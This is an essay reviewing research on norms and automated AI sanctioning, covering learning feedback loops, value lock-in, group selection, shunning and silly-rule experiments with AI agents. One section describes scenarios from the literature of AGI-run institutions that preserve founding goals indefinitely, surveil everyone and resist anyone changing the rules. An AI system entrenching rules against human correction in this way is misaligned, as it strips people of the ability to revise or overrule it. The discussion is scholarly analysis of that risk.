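People can also learn from outsiders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were visibly "richer and happier". They also cite Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns while isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Even if automated sanctioning is widespread in one town, the next town can still experiment. The third premise is much more worrying if a single company supplies both towns with the same system and rules.

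### When a system takes compliance for approval

An automated sanctioner needs a standard for what counts as a violation. If a person writes the standard down, the norm lasts until that person or a successor revises it. But the sanctioner could also infer the standard from what people do.

Suppose the housing association never had a rule about doors. Instead, it tells its camera system to charge $50 a month to any household whose house looks out of place on the street, and lets the system learn from photographs what looks out of place. Of the 100 front doors, 95 are green, because the builder got a good price on green paint. The system charges the other five households, three of them repaint, and the next photographs show 98 green doors. Ten years later, 60 households would prefer another color, but hardly any of them want to pay the charge, so the photographs still show 98 green doors. Nobody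 chose this norm, but in the system's data nearly everyone appears to support it.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analyzed a similar loop in opinions. In their model, people try to estimate some quantity from their own noisy measurements and also consult an AI, which pools everyone's stated views. They take its answer as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told it earlier, so they count the same evidence again in every round. The group ends up confident in a false answer if

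number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1,

where a trust of 1 means giving someone else's view the same weight as one's own. With 100 users, anything above 0.1 in each direction is enough.

The evidence from actual use is more tentative. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages across more than 700,000 chatbot conversations. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three model updates they could test. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and have not ruled out other causes.

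Their users adopt the AI's view because they trust it. On the green street, the charge is enough to change people's behavior whatever they believe, so the loop starts more easily. But it also depends on a cruder mistake, because the system has to fail to account for its own charges having produced the behavior it is learning from.

One might hope to fix this by retraining the system more often. Retraining is usually a way for people to influence AI, and *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) lists it as one, along with user feedback and regulation. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, show why it could work for personal AI assistants. In their model, the values that would serve people best change at speed *v* as conditions change, and people learn from experience at rate *w*. Their assistants have learned what they used to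 value and pull them back toward it with strength *a*, while updating at rate *m*. People's values then lag behind conditions by

(*v* / *w*) × (1 + *a* / *m*).

In the paper's default settings *a* equals *m*, so the assistants double the lag. If they updated five times as fast, they would lengthen it by only 20 percent.

The lag has wider effects if conditions depend partly on what people already value, as they do when institutions adapt to public opinion. People's values lag behind conditions, institutions follow those values, and both change more slowly. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. If institutions adapted to the public at the same rate at which people learn, conditions would change half as fast as they would under outside forces alone, and a third as fast with the default assistants.

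Frequent retraining helps in this model, which has no sanctions, because the assistants observe what their users value. A sanctioner that learns from behavior observes only what people do under threat of a charge, so if the camera system were retrained every night, it would be trained on the same 98 green doors each time.

To find out what residents want, the association needs evidence undistorted by the charges. It could survey residents anonymously, or suspend the charges on one block for a year and see what happens to the doors. A designer who knew about the loop could build in either check, so the fourth premise describes a danger rather than an inevitable result. But if the cameras cover every block and nobody ever suspends the charges, the association has no block without charges to compare with the others.

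AI systems could also mislead one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how, in a centralized government, one department's AI agents could spread a way of scoring citizens to other departments' agents until it became a general standard, with contrary evidence filtered out. Each department's scores would then seem to confirm the others'. Less centralized networks consolidate norms more slowly and leave more room for local differences.

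The learning loop has the least direct evidence of the four premises. The argument does not need it, because an operator who writes the rule down can also keep a norm going after people stop believing in it. The loop adds a way for this to happen when no operator wants it.

### Norms that outlast their makers

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how an institution could last even after its operators die, go bankrupt or lose elections. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

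Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about new cases. An AGI could discuss thousands of such cases with the founders, and the institution could store copies of the AGI around the world and consult them centuries later. Digital error correction would keep the copies from degrading.

The institution would also have to pursue its founding goals competently and without drifting from them. An AI system that learns on the job might gradually adopt other goals. To guard against this, the institution could restart an unaltered copy whenever a hard question came up, brief several copies differently and compare their answers. It could also have recently reset systems supervise the experienced ones. If some argument kept leading its systems to doubt the founding goals, the institution could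 keep them away from that argument or stop philosophical inquiry altogether.

Finally, it would have to prevent disruption. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an institution with uncontested military and economic power, which could assign an AI to watch each person. They estimate that renting computing power comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, round-the-clock surveillance would cost nearly $88,000 per person per year. They expect computing to become much cheaper and the economy much richer, and they doubt that the institution would need to watch people so closely.

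They attribute the instability of past governments to foreign intervention, the aging and death of leaders, new technologies that favored new values, and rebellion. A world government would have no foreign rivals, AI systems need not die, and technological change would matter less to a power that was already dominant. Rebellion is the cause most closely tied to how difficult enforcement is. Some coups succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. These soldiers and police are casting the vote described in the first premise by refusing to do work that the regime depends on. If loyal AI systems did that work, the regime would no longer need the consent of human soldiers and police.

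The philosopher William MacAskill applies this reasoning to constitutions in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power would train an AGI to understand a constitution and pursue its enforcement as a goal. The AGI could then run the country itself, or the military and police robots could obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. The operators would periodically reload the original version to check that later ones hadn't drifted. MacAskill likens this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court.

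The arrangement wouldn't have to be permanent from the start. Leaders who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill also thinks that people who can design their successors' minds may give them the prevailing moral norms, and that moral progress could suffer even without a dictator.

Neither work predicts that this will happen. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that highly stable institutions are feasible but allow that almost nobody might want to build one that its makers could never change. They admit that they can't exclude every source of drift, and they note that an institution could be safe from revolution and still let people change it by voting. MacAskill thinks that events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have extremely persistent effects, but says he isn't confident. One reader of his summary, Forethought's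 *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asked whether AI institutions with conflicting values would compete, so that natural selection kept changing which values prevailed. MacAskill's paper avoids this outcome by assuming that either one group dominates or defense becomes much easier than attack.

These institutions are mostly created by people who have enormous power and want to make something last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do suggest that values might stabilize by default, but in a world where humans are immortal and no major technologies remain to be invented. The housing association has only a few cameras and isn't trying to make its norm last. Its norm would also be far easier to end. An AGI built to enforce a constitution would resist anyone who tried to change the rules, whereas the association could let its residents paint their doors by changing one setting,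 provided someone there realized they wanted to.

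## The case that other forces, not enforcement cost, decide which norms survive

Making sanctions easier would keep bad norms alive only if the difficulty of sanctioning now helps to end them, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. People already punish one another in ways that take almost no effort, such as gossiping about a neighbor or declining to help him, and customs such as dueling lasted for centuries with only people to enforce them. If norms serve people reasonably well, the leading alternative explanation is competition between groups. If that explanation is right, automated sanctioning would change much less than the comparison of enforcement to a vote suggests.

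### How competition between groups selects norms

Boyd and Richerson's result about punishment does not explain why societies commonly forbid theft and none requires eight hours of electric shocks a day. One widely accepted explanation is cultural group selection, in which norms spread because the groups that hold them win conflicts, grow faster or attract imitators. Espín, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2022), in *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, describe how punishment and reputation can stabilize food taboos, clothing customs and even female genital cutting within a group. Competition between groups then favors the norms that benefit the group as a whole.

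A hypothetical region has twenty farming valleys. In ten of them, people refuse to help with the harvest of anyone who skips his share of work on the irrigation ditches. In the other ten, people believe that digging offends the river, and they refuse to help anyone who digs. Both norms are stable and take equal effort to enforce. But the valleys with ditches grow more grain, so their people can raise more children, who settle empty land and take the norm with them. They may also win wars against hungrier neighbors. Families from the dry valleys move in and adopt the local rules, and people who stay behind may see the full granaries and start digging too. After some generations, most people live under the useful norm, even though the harmful one never became harder to enforce.

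These routes don't all favor norms with merit. Conquest favors norms that produce good soldiers, even if life under them is bad, and population growth favors norms that produce large families. Migration probably comes closest to rewarding merit, since people move to places where they expect to live better, but it works only if they are free to leave and if newcomers adopt the local rules. Imitation rewards merit only if people copy the customs that made their neighbors successful. Farmers who envy the harvest in the next valley might copy its ditches, but they might also copy its harvest festival.

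Espín and colleagues tested whether people punish in defense of their group's norms, in an experiment with 320 people from five small towns in southern Spain. Some were Gitanos (Spanish Roma) and the rest were from the non-Gitano majority. Participants played a public goods game once, in anonymous groups of four, and could then pay €1 to take €3 from another player. In all-Gitano groups, players did not punish those who failed to cooperate. In groups with two Gitanos and two non-Gitanos, both Gitano and non-Gitano players harshly punished Gitanos who failed to cooperate. Espín and colleagues conclude that Gitanos, especially the men, punished to protect their ethnic identity, while non-Gitanos punished to protect a norm of universal cooperation. They argue that the rival theory that people punish to deter others from mistreating them and their allies can't explain this pattern.

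The price of punishment was the same in every group, but people punished the same behavior in one setting and not in the other, so something besides price affects which norms people enforce. The experiment doesn't show that better norms spread, because it lasted a single round and no group had a chance to outgrow or imitate another.

### What uniform enforcement would do to that competition

Competition between groups can select only among norms that differ from group to group. In *Reciprocity*, a critical review of research on punishment, Guala (2012) says that cooperation evolves this way in simulations only if members of the same group behave fairly similarly, groups differ from one another, and members of more cooperative groups survive at a higher rate.

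Automated sanctioning could strengthen cultural group selection by making members of the same group behave more alike. Suppose the ditch norm is worth 10 to each household if everyone complies, and proportionally less if fewer do. At 60 percent compliance, households in the ditch valleys are 6 better off than they would be without ditches. If cameras raised compliance to 95 percent, those households would be 9.5 better off, and other valleys would notice the advantage more easily. Valleys that ran their own systems and wrote their own rules might therefore learn sooner which rules work.

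The same technology could also make the valleys more alike. Suppose people compare their valley with another picked at random. If the twenty valleys are split evenly between the two norms, the norms differ in 53 percent of comparisons. If nineteen valleys share a norm, they differ in 10 percent. If one system enforces the same norm in all twenty, they never differ. Competition then cannot remove the norm, even if it is the one against digging, because a family that moved would find the same rule and no valley would have full granaries for others to envy.

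This reply depends on the valleys having the same rules, but valleys with a common supplier could still have different ones. A company could sell them all the same cameras and let each valley decide what counts as a violation. Some valleys would probably never change the default settings, though, so a default can spread with the product whether or not it helps anyone.

Competition between suppliers would not necessarily favor better norms either. Landlords, companies and councils would choose the systems, so the system that suited them best would be the most successful. It would also suit residents to the extent that they could vote the council out or move to another landlord.

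*Punishment and the Potency of Group Selection* raises a separate worry that punishment can weaken group selection even without uniform rules. In its model, two people act in turn, and each can gain by doing someone else a greater harm. A selfish person who acts second will harm somebody anyway and doesn't care whom, so he can credibly threaten to retaliate if the first person harms him. This threat deters a selfish first person from harming him. An altruist who acts second harms nobody, so she has no credible threat, and a selfish first person takes advantage of her. Because punishment makes selfish people treat one another better, groups with many selfish members do less badly. More altruistic groups then lose some of their advantage, and fewer altruists survive.

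This is weak evidence that punishment would stop competition from improving norms. The model is about how much people care for others, whereas the valleys compete over rules. Its result also depends on altruists being unwilling to punish. In standard models, some altruists do punish, and punishment helps altruism to evolve. Even in this model, punishment can raise or lower overall welfare, because it makes selfish people more common but also makes them behave better.

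### Sanctions that already cost very little

Enforcement cost can't have removed many norms if it was close to zero. Guala reviewed anthropologists' accounts of small societies without central government and found no evidence that people there sustain cooperation by punishing at a material loss to themselves. They mostly ridicule offenders, gossip about them or exclude them. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner recorded 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana. Punishers suffered bad consequences in 8 percent of them, but that figure includes consequences such as a broken friendship or the departure of a group member. Physical confrontation occurred in 2 percent of the episodes and never caused serious injury. Guala puts the share in which punishers suffered a material loss at or near zero.

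People also choose methods of punishment that protect them. Guala cites research by Natalie Henrich on Chaldeans in Detroit, who reproached one another directly only over small matters such as recycling. They dealt with serious violations through gossip, which hurts the offender's reputation without exposing any particular accuser. Exclusion is safer for similar reasons. When a whole camp stops sharing with someone, everyone shares the burden equally, so second-order free riders gain no advantage over those who punish.

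Casari (2012), in *Weak reciprocity alone cannot explain peer punishment*, replied that field evidence is hard to interpret and that Guala's claims need qualification. One difficulty is that Wiessner could record only the sanctions that people imposed. If people held back whenever punishing looked dangerous, the recorded cases would show low enforcement costs even though those costs had a large effect on which norms people enforced. Guala's own material partly fits this reading. People in these societies mostly ignore those who shirk. In the few laboratory experiments that allowed retaliation, players avenged about a quarter of the sanctions, and cooperation fell much as it does in experiments without punishment.

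Gossip takes little effort, but someone still has to want to do it. The earlier argument can therefore rest on enforcement depending on willing people, even if it isn't difficult. An automated sanctioner could preserve an unpopular norm even where sanctioning already took people no effort.

### Shunning that pays

Refusing to help a violator can even leave the sanctioner better off. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) models a group whose members first decide whether to contribute to a joint project, then spend a long time helping one another. In each round, one randomly chosen member needs help, and each of the others can provide it at a small loss to themselves.

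Some members, whom Panchanathan and Boyd call Shunners, contribute to the project and help only people in good standing. A member who didn't contribute is in bad standing for life. A member who contributed but then failed to help someone in good standing is in bad standing until he helps again. A Shunner who turns away someone in bad standing saves the cost of helping without hurting his own reputation. A contributor who helps everyone bears that cost and gains nothing by it. He is the second-order free rider, who has the advantage in most models but is at a disadvantage in this one.

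Once Shunners are common, members do better by contributing than by neither contributing nor helping anyone if, in a large group where nobody makes mistakes,

average number of rounds × (value of help − cost of giving it) > cost of contributing.

If help costs 1 to give and is worth 2 to receive, and mutual aid lasts 20 rounds on average, Shunners can sustain a norm that costs each member up to 20. In a group of 100 whose members fail to help 5 percent of the time by mistake, the limit is about 18. The limit doesn't depend on the value of the project, and Panchanathan and Boyd conclude that shunning can stabilize norms that cost more than they are worth. The cost of enforcement could not have filtered out such norms, because enforcing them saved people money.

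However, the model assumes that everyone knows how everyone else has behaved. Villagers may know nearly this much about each other, but residents of a large city don't. An AI system that kept a record of each person's violations and showed it to potential employers, landlords and neighbors could provide that information. It wouldn't have to penalize anyone itself, since people would have their own reasons for refusing to deal with someone in bad standing. Sanctions that already take little effort in a village could then work among millions of strangers.

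Even without AI, shunning also makes norms hard to introduce or replace. Suppose a few Shunners live among people who help one another but ignore the joint project. The Shunners refuse to help the majority, who see this as bad behavior and stop helping them. Panchanathan and Boyd found a similar difficulty when a few people tried to replace one project with another, such as preserving a forest instead of clearing it. They suggest that a norm that is beneficial on balance could become established through chance fluctuations within a group, competition between groups, or less successful groups adopting the ideas of more successful ones.

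### Harmful norms that keep order

A norm can also survive because it settles an unrelated question. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* (Salahshour, 2022) models people who play two games, one after the other. In the first, each person decides whether to give up some payoff to benefit someone else. In the second, each person either insists or yields, like two drivers who meet at a one-lane bridge. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists earns 5 and the one who yields earns 1. If both yield, they earn 3 each, and if both insist, they earn nothing.

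People can use what someone did in the first game to decide how to treat him in the second. In one stable outcome, people who followed the norm insist when they meet people who didn't, and those who didn't yield. Followers then earn 4 more than non-followers, so the norm can last if following it lowers their payoff by less than 4. Nobody loses anything by enforcing it, because a person does best to insist when he expects the other to yield, and to yield when he expects the other to insist.

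As in Panchanathan and Boyd's model, the condition includes the cost of following the norm but not its benefit. People could mark themselves out by helping a stranger or by burning some of their own grain. Salahshour notes that even a norm that only does harm can evolve, and would create order just as effectively. Such a norm does some good by preventing standoffs at the bridge, but a marker with no cost would prevent them too. The result is less robust if the second game rewards people for making the same choice instead of opposite choices, because the norm then emerges from only a narrow range of starting conditions.

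These two models support the claim that enforcement cost was never the main factor deciding which norms survive, but they don't support the claim that removing it would be harmless. If sanctions are free or profitable and a norm's benefit has no effect on whether people follow it, getting rid of harmful norms depends mostly on competition between groups. The more it depends on differences between groups, the more people would lose if automated systems enforced the same rules everywhere.

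### Rules that people cannot enforce together

People may be unable to enforce some norms, however low the cost of enforcement. A witness who acts alone risks retaliation and may achieve nothing, so she often wants to sanction a violator only if she expects others to do the same. Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues used this fact in *Why norms are categorical* (2018) to explain why people enforce rules about kinds of acts much more readily than rules about amounts of harm.

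In one example, two countries are supposed to sanction any government that kills more than 1 percent of its civilians. Each makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the deaths and decides without consulting the other. In one numerical version of the model, each country earns 4 if both impose sanctions or both stay out. If only one imposes sanctions, it earns nothing and the other earns 2. A country should therefore impose sanctions only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

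Now suppose a country's estimate is exactly 1 percent. The other country's estimate is equally likely to be above or below that, so the chance that it will impose sanctions is about half, and the first country doesn't impose them. Each country can work out that the other won't act on an estimate close to 1 percent, which makes it unsafe to act on slightly higher estimates, then on higher ones still, until neither country imposes sanctions for any number of deaths. The countries can't avoid this by agreeing to count every estimate simply as "above" or "below", because each still knows how close its own estimate was. In Hoffman and colleagues' simulations of such norms, people ended up either always sanctioning or never sanctioning.

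Enforcement of a chemical weapons ban doesn't fail in this way. Suppose a government has used the weapons in one case out of five, and two other countries each run a test that gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time. A country that finds residue can then be 79 percent sure that the other has found it too. This is above the two-thirds needed for sanctions, so both impose them.

The need to coordinate therefore limits which norms can last, but it doesn't favor the ones that serve people best. Hoffman and colleagues point out that the Jim Crow South made Black people give up their seats to white people under a "one drop" definition of race, and never required everyone with darker skin to stand for anyone with lighter skin. This norm was vicious, but people could enforce it because it was categorical. A rule that tracked actual harm would often be better for a group, but its members may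 be unable to enforce it together. Hoffman and colleagues take this as evidence that group benefits alone can't explain morality.

An automated sanctioner could remove this limit. Hoffman and colleagues note that people can coordinate on a threshold if they all see the same reading. For example, Harvard students could have a norm of wearing flip-flops only when the large thermometer overlooking Harvard Square shows at least 95 degrees. A single enforcer that can act alone, such as an environmental agency, can also use a threshold.

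Suppose the residents of an apartment building are willing to shun noisy neighbors. Each hears a party from a different room and can't be sure how loud it seemed to the others, so they can enforce a ban on drums but not a limit of 70 decibels. If an AI system sent them all the same reading, they could enforce the limit instead, which would let people play the drums quietly. But they could just as easily enforce a minimum politeness score, even one that measured politeness badly, as long as they all saw the same score.

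If residents relied on different AI systems with slightly different readings, they would again be unsure what the others had seen, so they need a shared system to enforce fine distinctions together. A system shared within one building still lets other buildings have different rules. If many cities used the same one, people could enforce more kinds of norms, but they would have fewer places to look for evidence that another norm works better.

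### Punishment that pays for itself

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* challenges cultural group selection with simulations in which punishment spreads because it benefits the punisher. Agents remember who has punished them and cooperate whenever that individual is in their group. A punisher gets ahead if this later cooperation adds more to his payoff than punishing took away. He can't get ahead just by hurting others, because punishing lowers his own payoff by 1 and the target's by only 0.9.

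Agents that could remember who had punished them sustained cooperation without competition between groups. In groups of 20, where each contribution took 1 unit from the contributor and gave every member 0.8, agents evolved to punish only about 10 percent of the free riding they saw and cooperated at least 90 percent of the time. When agents could not remember who had punished them, punishment almost disappeared. Agents also punished more when cooperation was more valuable.

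If human punishment evolved in this way, people should mostly enforce norms that benefit them, and real norms should be less arbitrary than Boyd and Richerson's result allows. Under the moralistic strategy, a norm's benefit is irrelevant because people who fail to punish are themselves punished, but the paper questions whether people actually do this. The simulations can't show how often harmful norms would arise, though, because agents could punish only free riders and never cooperators. A norm that benefits its enforcer may also still be bad for everyone else.

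This objection to group selection strengthens the case that enforcement cost matters. In the simulations, agents who punish without getting enough cooperation in return fall behind, so punishment lasts only where it brings enough cooperation. If punishers gave up nothing by punishing, those who enforced pointless rules would no longer fall behind. Boyd and Richerson's followers can say that competition between groups would eventually remove such rules. Someone who thinks cooperation doesn't need that competition has to rely more on the punisher's own gains and losses.

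Automation would change whose gains and losses affect whether a norm is enforced. A neighbor who punishes someone for neglecting shared irrigation ditches gets more water if the punishment works. A valley council that ran an automated system and whose members farmed the same land would also have reason to drop a rule that ruined the harvest, but a distant company paid for each household it monitored might not.

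## The case that cheap, consistent sanctioning would do mostly good

Harmful norms can last too long, but useful norms can also fail because hardly anyone enforces them. New Yorkers, for example, want clean sidewalks but don't have them. Students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment contributed far more to a shared fund once they could punish one another. If most norms are like these, useful but poorly enforced, easier enforcement should help people more often than it hurts them.

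Suppose a town has ten norms. Eight would each make the town better off by 3 units if everyone complied, two would each make it worse off by 3, and partial compliance has a proportional effect. If automated sanctioning raised compliance with all ten from 60 percent to 90 percent, the town would gain 7.2 from the useful norms and lose 1.8 from the harmful ones. Automated sanctioning can therefore do good overall even if some norms are bad. This argument fails if the harmful norms do more total damage than the useful ones do good, or if the useful norms would have lasted anyway and only the harmful ones depended on automated sanctioning.

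Some researchers go further and defend arbitrary norms themselves, arguing that rules with no direct use can help a group enforce the rules that matter. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield has worked on both arguments.

### One classification, many enforcers

In the account of norms that Hadfield developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast, a group first needs a shared classification of acts as punishable or not. It then needs members who punish the punishable acts, for instance by mocking the offender or refusing to deal with him. When enough members punish according to the same classification, people avoid those acts out of self-interest. Hadfield and Weingast call this a normative social order. They focus on getting people to punish, and to punish the same things, because compliance follows from that.

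The classification can be implicit in how people behave, or somebody can announce it. In medieval Iceland, a law speaker publicly stated which acts were unlawful and citizen juries declared violators outlaws, but there were no public enforcers. Ordinary people had a duty to shun an outlaw, and they could take his property or kill him without penalty.

When people enforce whatever an accepted authority announces, changing the announcement changes the norm. Legislatures have required seat belts and forbidden businesses to turn away customers because of their race, and after a period of adjustment people switched to enforcing the new rules. On this account, strong enforcement is compatible with change as long as the people who live under the rules have some control over whoever announces them.

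Hadfield worries that AI could weaken enforcement. Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent choose its suppliers. A human buyer might drop a supplier who ignores court orders, but an agent that considers only price and quality would keep him. In the earlier example, punishers had to exceed 25 percent of the group to sustain the norm, so the norm is safe if 40 percent of people punish. If AI agents that never punish then take over half of all dealings, a violator meets a punisher only 20 percent of the time, and the norm declines. Hadfield therefore wants AI agents to help with enforcement, for example by refusing to do business with those who flout the law.

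Hadfield imagines many agents acting for many different people, each of whom could withhold cooperation, which is quite different from a housing association's camera system. She also values the power to refuse. If a government, without any legal basis, tells employers to fire its critics, she expects much of the protection to come from employers who refuse and from peers who approve of their refusal. Her account supports more enforcement, but not a single system that enforces everything.

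### Telling a norm from a habit

To take part in enforcement, an AI system would need what Hadfield calls normative competence, the ability to notice that a group is sanctioning someone, work out which act provoked the sanction, and adjust its own behavior. She doubts developers can supply this ability as a list of rules, because norms are too numerous and change too quickly.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield co-wrote, tested language models for this ability. Two AI agents discussed difficult multiple-choice questions while following a made-up rule, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". A newcomer that had not been told the rule could improve its answers by reading theirs, but whenever it broke the rule, they replied only "No response."

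Newcomers that could consult only a record of the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when they used Claude Sonnet, a much more capable model. They did better with an added component dedicated to inferring the rule and editing their messages to fit it, though their success varied widely with the type of rule and the model used for the component.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents personal quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the real rule best also copied the most quirks. In one case the rule required only one symbol, but the newcomer concluded that every message also needed a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish".

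Children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying has a downside. To test whether the models would also copy less, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomers' messages to 200 words and introduced quirks that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and compliance with the real rule both dropped steeply, by more than half for the strongest model, apparently because the newcomers kept copying the quirks.

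These newcomers only had to obey. If they had also enforced what they thought they had learned, they would have penalized others for leaving out the sonnet, and one agent's habit could have become a rule for everyone. A designer can avoid this mistake by telling the system the rule, but the system would then enforce only written rules and not the group's unwritten norms.

### What pointless rules reveal

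*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* calls a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, and silly if it doesn't. Its example of silly rules comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, which they smoke over a grill, and they keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips, ethnographers counted 402 arrows, but the men used only nine of them and usually hunted with a shotgun. One man makes unusually long arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialize with the rest of the village.

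The paper's explanation is that silly rules let people see whether their neighbors still punish violations. Each interaction in its model involves a potential victim, a bystander, and an outsider who obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. The victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys an important rule and loses 1 when he breaks it, but has nothing at stake when the rule is silly. Punishers give up a small part of their payoff to show that they are willing to punish. Members can leave the group at any time for a payoff of zero, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers.

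Suppose that 60 percent of a group's members are punishers. A member who has watched 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers estimates the share correctly, and seeing one more non-punisher lowers her estimate only to 59 percent. If something shakes her confidence, so that she still guesses 60 percent but gives her past experience the weight of only two observations, a single non-punisher lowers her estimate to 40 percent. She may then leave a group that would have served her well. If nine in ten interactions involve silly rules, she sees ten bystanders for every one whose behavior could hurt her, so a few unlucky encounters are less likely to mislead her.

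In simulations of groups of 100 with shaken confidence and low costs, about three-quarters of the groups with many silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse, and those that survived had lost most of their members. In other simulations, only 40 percent of members were punishers, so members were worse off staying than leaving. Groups with many silly rules broke up sooner in those simulations, which was better for their members.

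The benefit depends on members being unsure how many people punish and on silly rules being a light burden. When members already had good estimates, silly rules only added to their burden. Groups with many such rules shrank and collapsed more often, and they collapsed quickly when the rules were more burdensome.

### When a machine enforces both kinds of rule

Automated sanctioning would make silly rules easier to enforce, but it could also destroy the information that makes them worth having. Suppose a resident thinks it equally likely that 80 percent or 20 percent of her neighbors punish violations. She then sees someone break a harmless dress code and a neighbor object. The chance that 80 percent of her neighbors punish violations rises from one-half to four-fifths.

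Now suppose a machine sanctions 90 percent of violations, neighbors respond only to those it misses, and she can't tell who imposed a given sanction. A violation would lead to a sanction 98 percent of the time if most neighbors punish and 92 percent of the time if few do. Seeing a sanction therefore raises her estimate of the chance that most neighbors punish from 50 percent to only about 52 percent. She would still learn a lot from an unpunished violation, but she would rarely see one. If the machine sanctioned every violation, she would learn nothing about whether her neighbors punish.

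Someone who saw a machine enforce a dress code would learn that the machine was working, which is reassuring if it also enforces the important rules. But its operator could tell her that more directly, without enforcing a dress code, by publishing how often the machine detects theft or dangerous driving. Automation therefore weakens the defense of arbitrary norms as a source of this information, even if it strengthens the case for enforcing important ones.

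She might still need to know about her neighbors, because she can't learn from a machine that watches the street whether they will keep a private promise or what they would do if the system failed. The machine could also hide a loss of support for the rules. In the simulations, people left a group sooner when silly rules helped them see that punishers had become scarce. If a machine replaces the missing punishers, people won't notice the shortage. This may be harmless while the rules remain useful, because the machine still protects potential victims. But if the rules have stopped being useful, people lose an early sign that others have noticed it too.

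*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* raises this problem but doesn't resolve it. Its closing questions include whether silly rules would lose some of their value as signals once robots learned and enforced them, and whether, conversely, large numbers of self-driving cars that ignored drivers' silly rules would deprive people of chances to see whether others enforce norms. One compromise would be for AI systems to follow silly rules but leave enforcement to people. Another would be to label each sanction so that observers could tell whether a person had objected.

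### A taboo on a harmless berry

Members of these simulated groups already know how to punish. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) examined whether a silly rule could also help a group learn to punish. Its agents were neural networks that began by acting at random and learned by trial and error which actions earned points.

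Each population had 12 agents, eight of which foraged together in each episode of 1,000 time steps. Berries came in 24 colors and were worth 4 points each, but one color was poisonous. An agent that ate a poisonous berry earned only 1 point per berry, starting 100 time steps later. By then it had eaten many other berries, so it had trouble learning which color was poisonous.

Agents could also fire a punishing beam, which took 35 points from the target and 20 from the agent that fired it. Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

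- With no rules, firing the beam never paid.
- With the important rule, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed color in the eyes of the others, though it couldn't see the change itself. An agent that hit a marked target received 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappeared.
- With the silly rule added, agents were marked for eating either the poisonous berry or one particular harmless berry.

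Even a correct punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points. Poisoning took away 3 points per berry, so a punishment raised the total only if it kept the group from eating about seven berries while poisoned.

The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a rule against eating it. After the initial learning, agents with this rule earned more reward than agents without rules, even counting the reward lost to punishment. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry increased reward further for a while. When training was divided into ten equal periods, the groups with the extra taboo earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the result for the sixth is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

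An earlier version of the work, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, has the same test statistics but gives the periods as the third to the fifth, probably because they were counted differently. In both versions, the group earned more only in the middle of training.

The benefit came from the order in which agents learned. They first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones. They learned which berries to avoid only after punishment had become reliable. A second taboo led to more violations early on, which gave agents more practice at chasing and hitting violators, a skill they could use to enforce both rules. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one.

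Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that punished more often early in training spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). In the populations with both rules, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could be due to chance. Köster and colleagues also tested agents one at a time, in a room containing only a berry or a marked player. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish the marked player and more reluctant to eat the poison.

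The 2020 version also reports that some populations with only the important rule relapsed into punishing innocent agents, while none that also had the silly rule did. The silly rule tended to help more when there were more agents, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, though the benefit did not rise steadily with any of them.

### Who needs the practice

The experiment leaves out much of what makes enforcement difficult. The game specifies which berries are taboo, marks every violator without error, and rewards any agent that punishes correctly. Because of that reward, second-order free riding isn't a problem. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied a "hefty reward" and did not show how the rules or the willingness to punish would arise. The game also doesn't ensure that an extra taboo is harmless. A taboo on an unusually nutritious berry would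 have given the agents the same practice while depriving them of food.

Agents need practice at sanctioning only while they are learning to do it. A company could train an automated sanctioner in simulation before deploying copies of it. If it promptly sanctioned every agent that ate the poison, the others could learn to avoid the poison without a second, pointless taboo. The experiment is therefore better evidence for enforcing useful rules consistently than for adding pointless ones.

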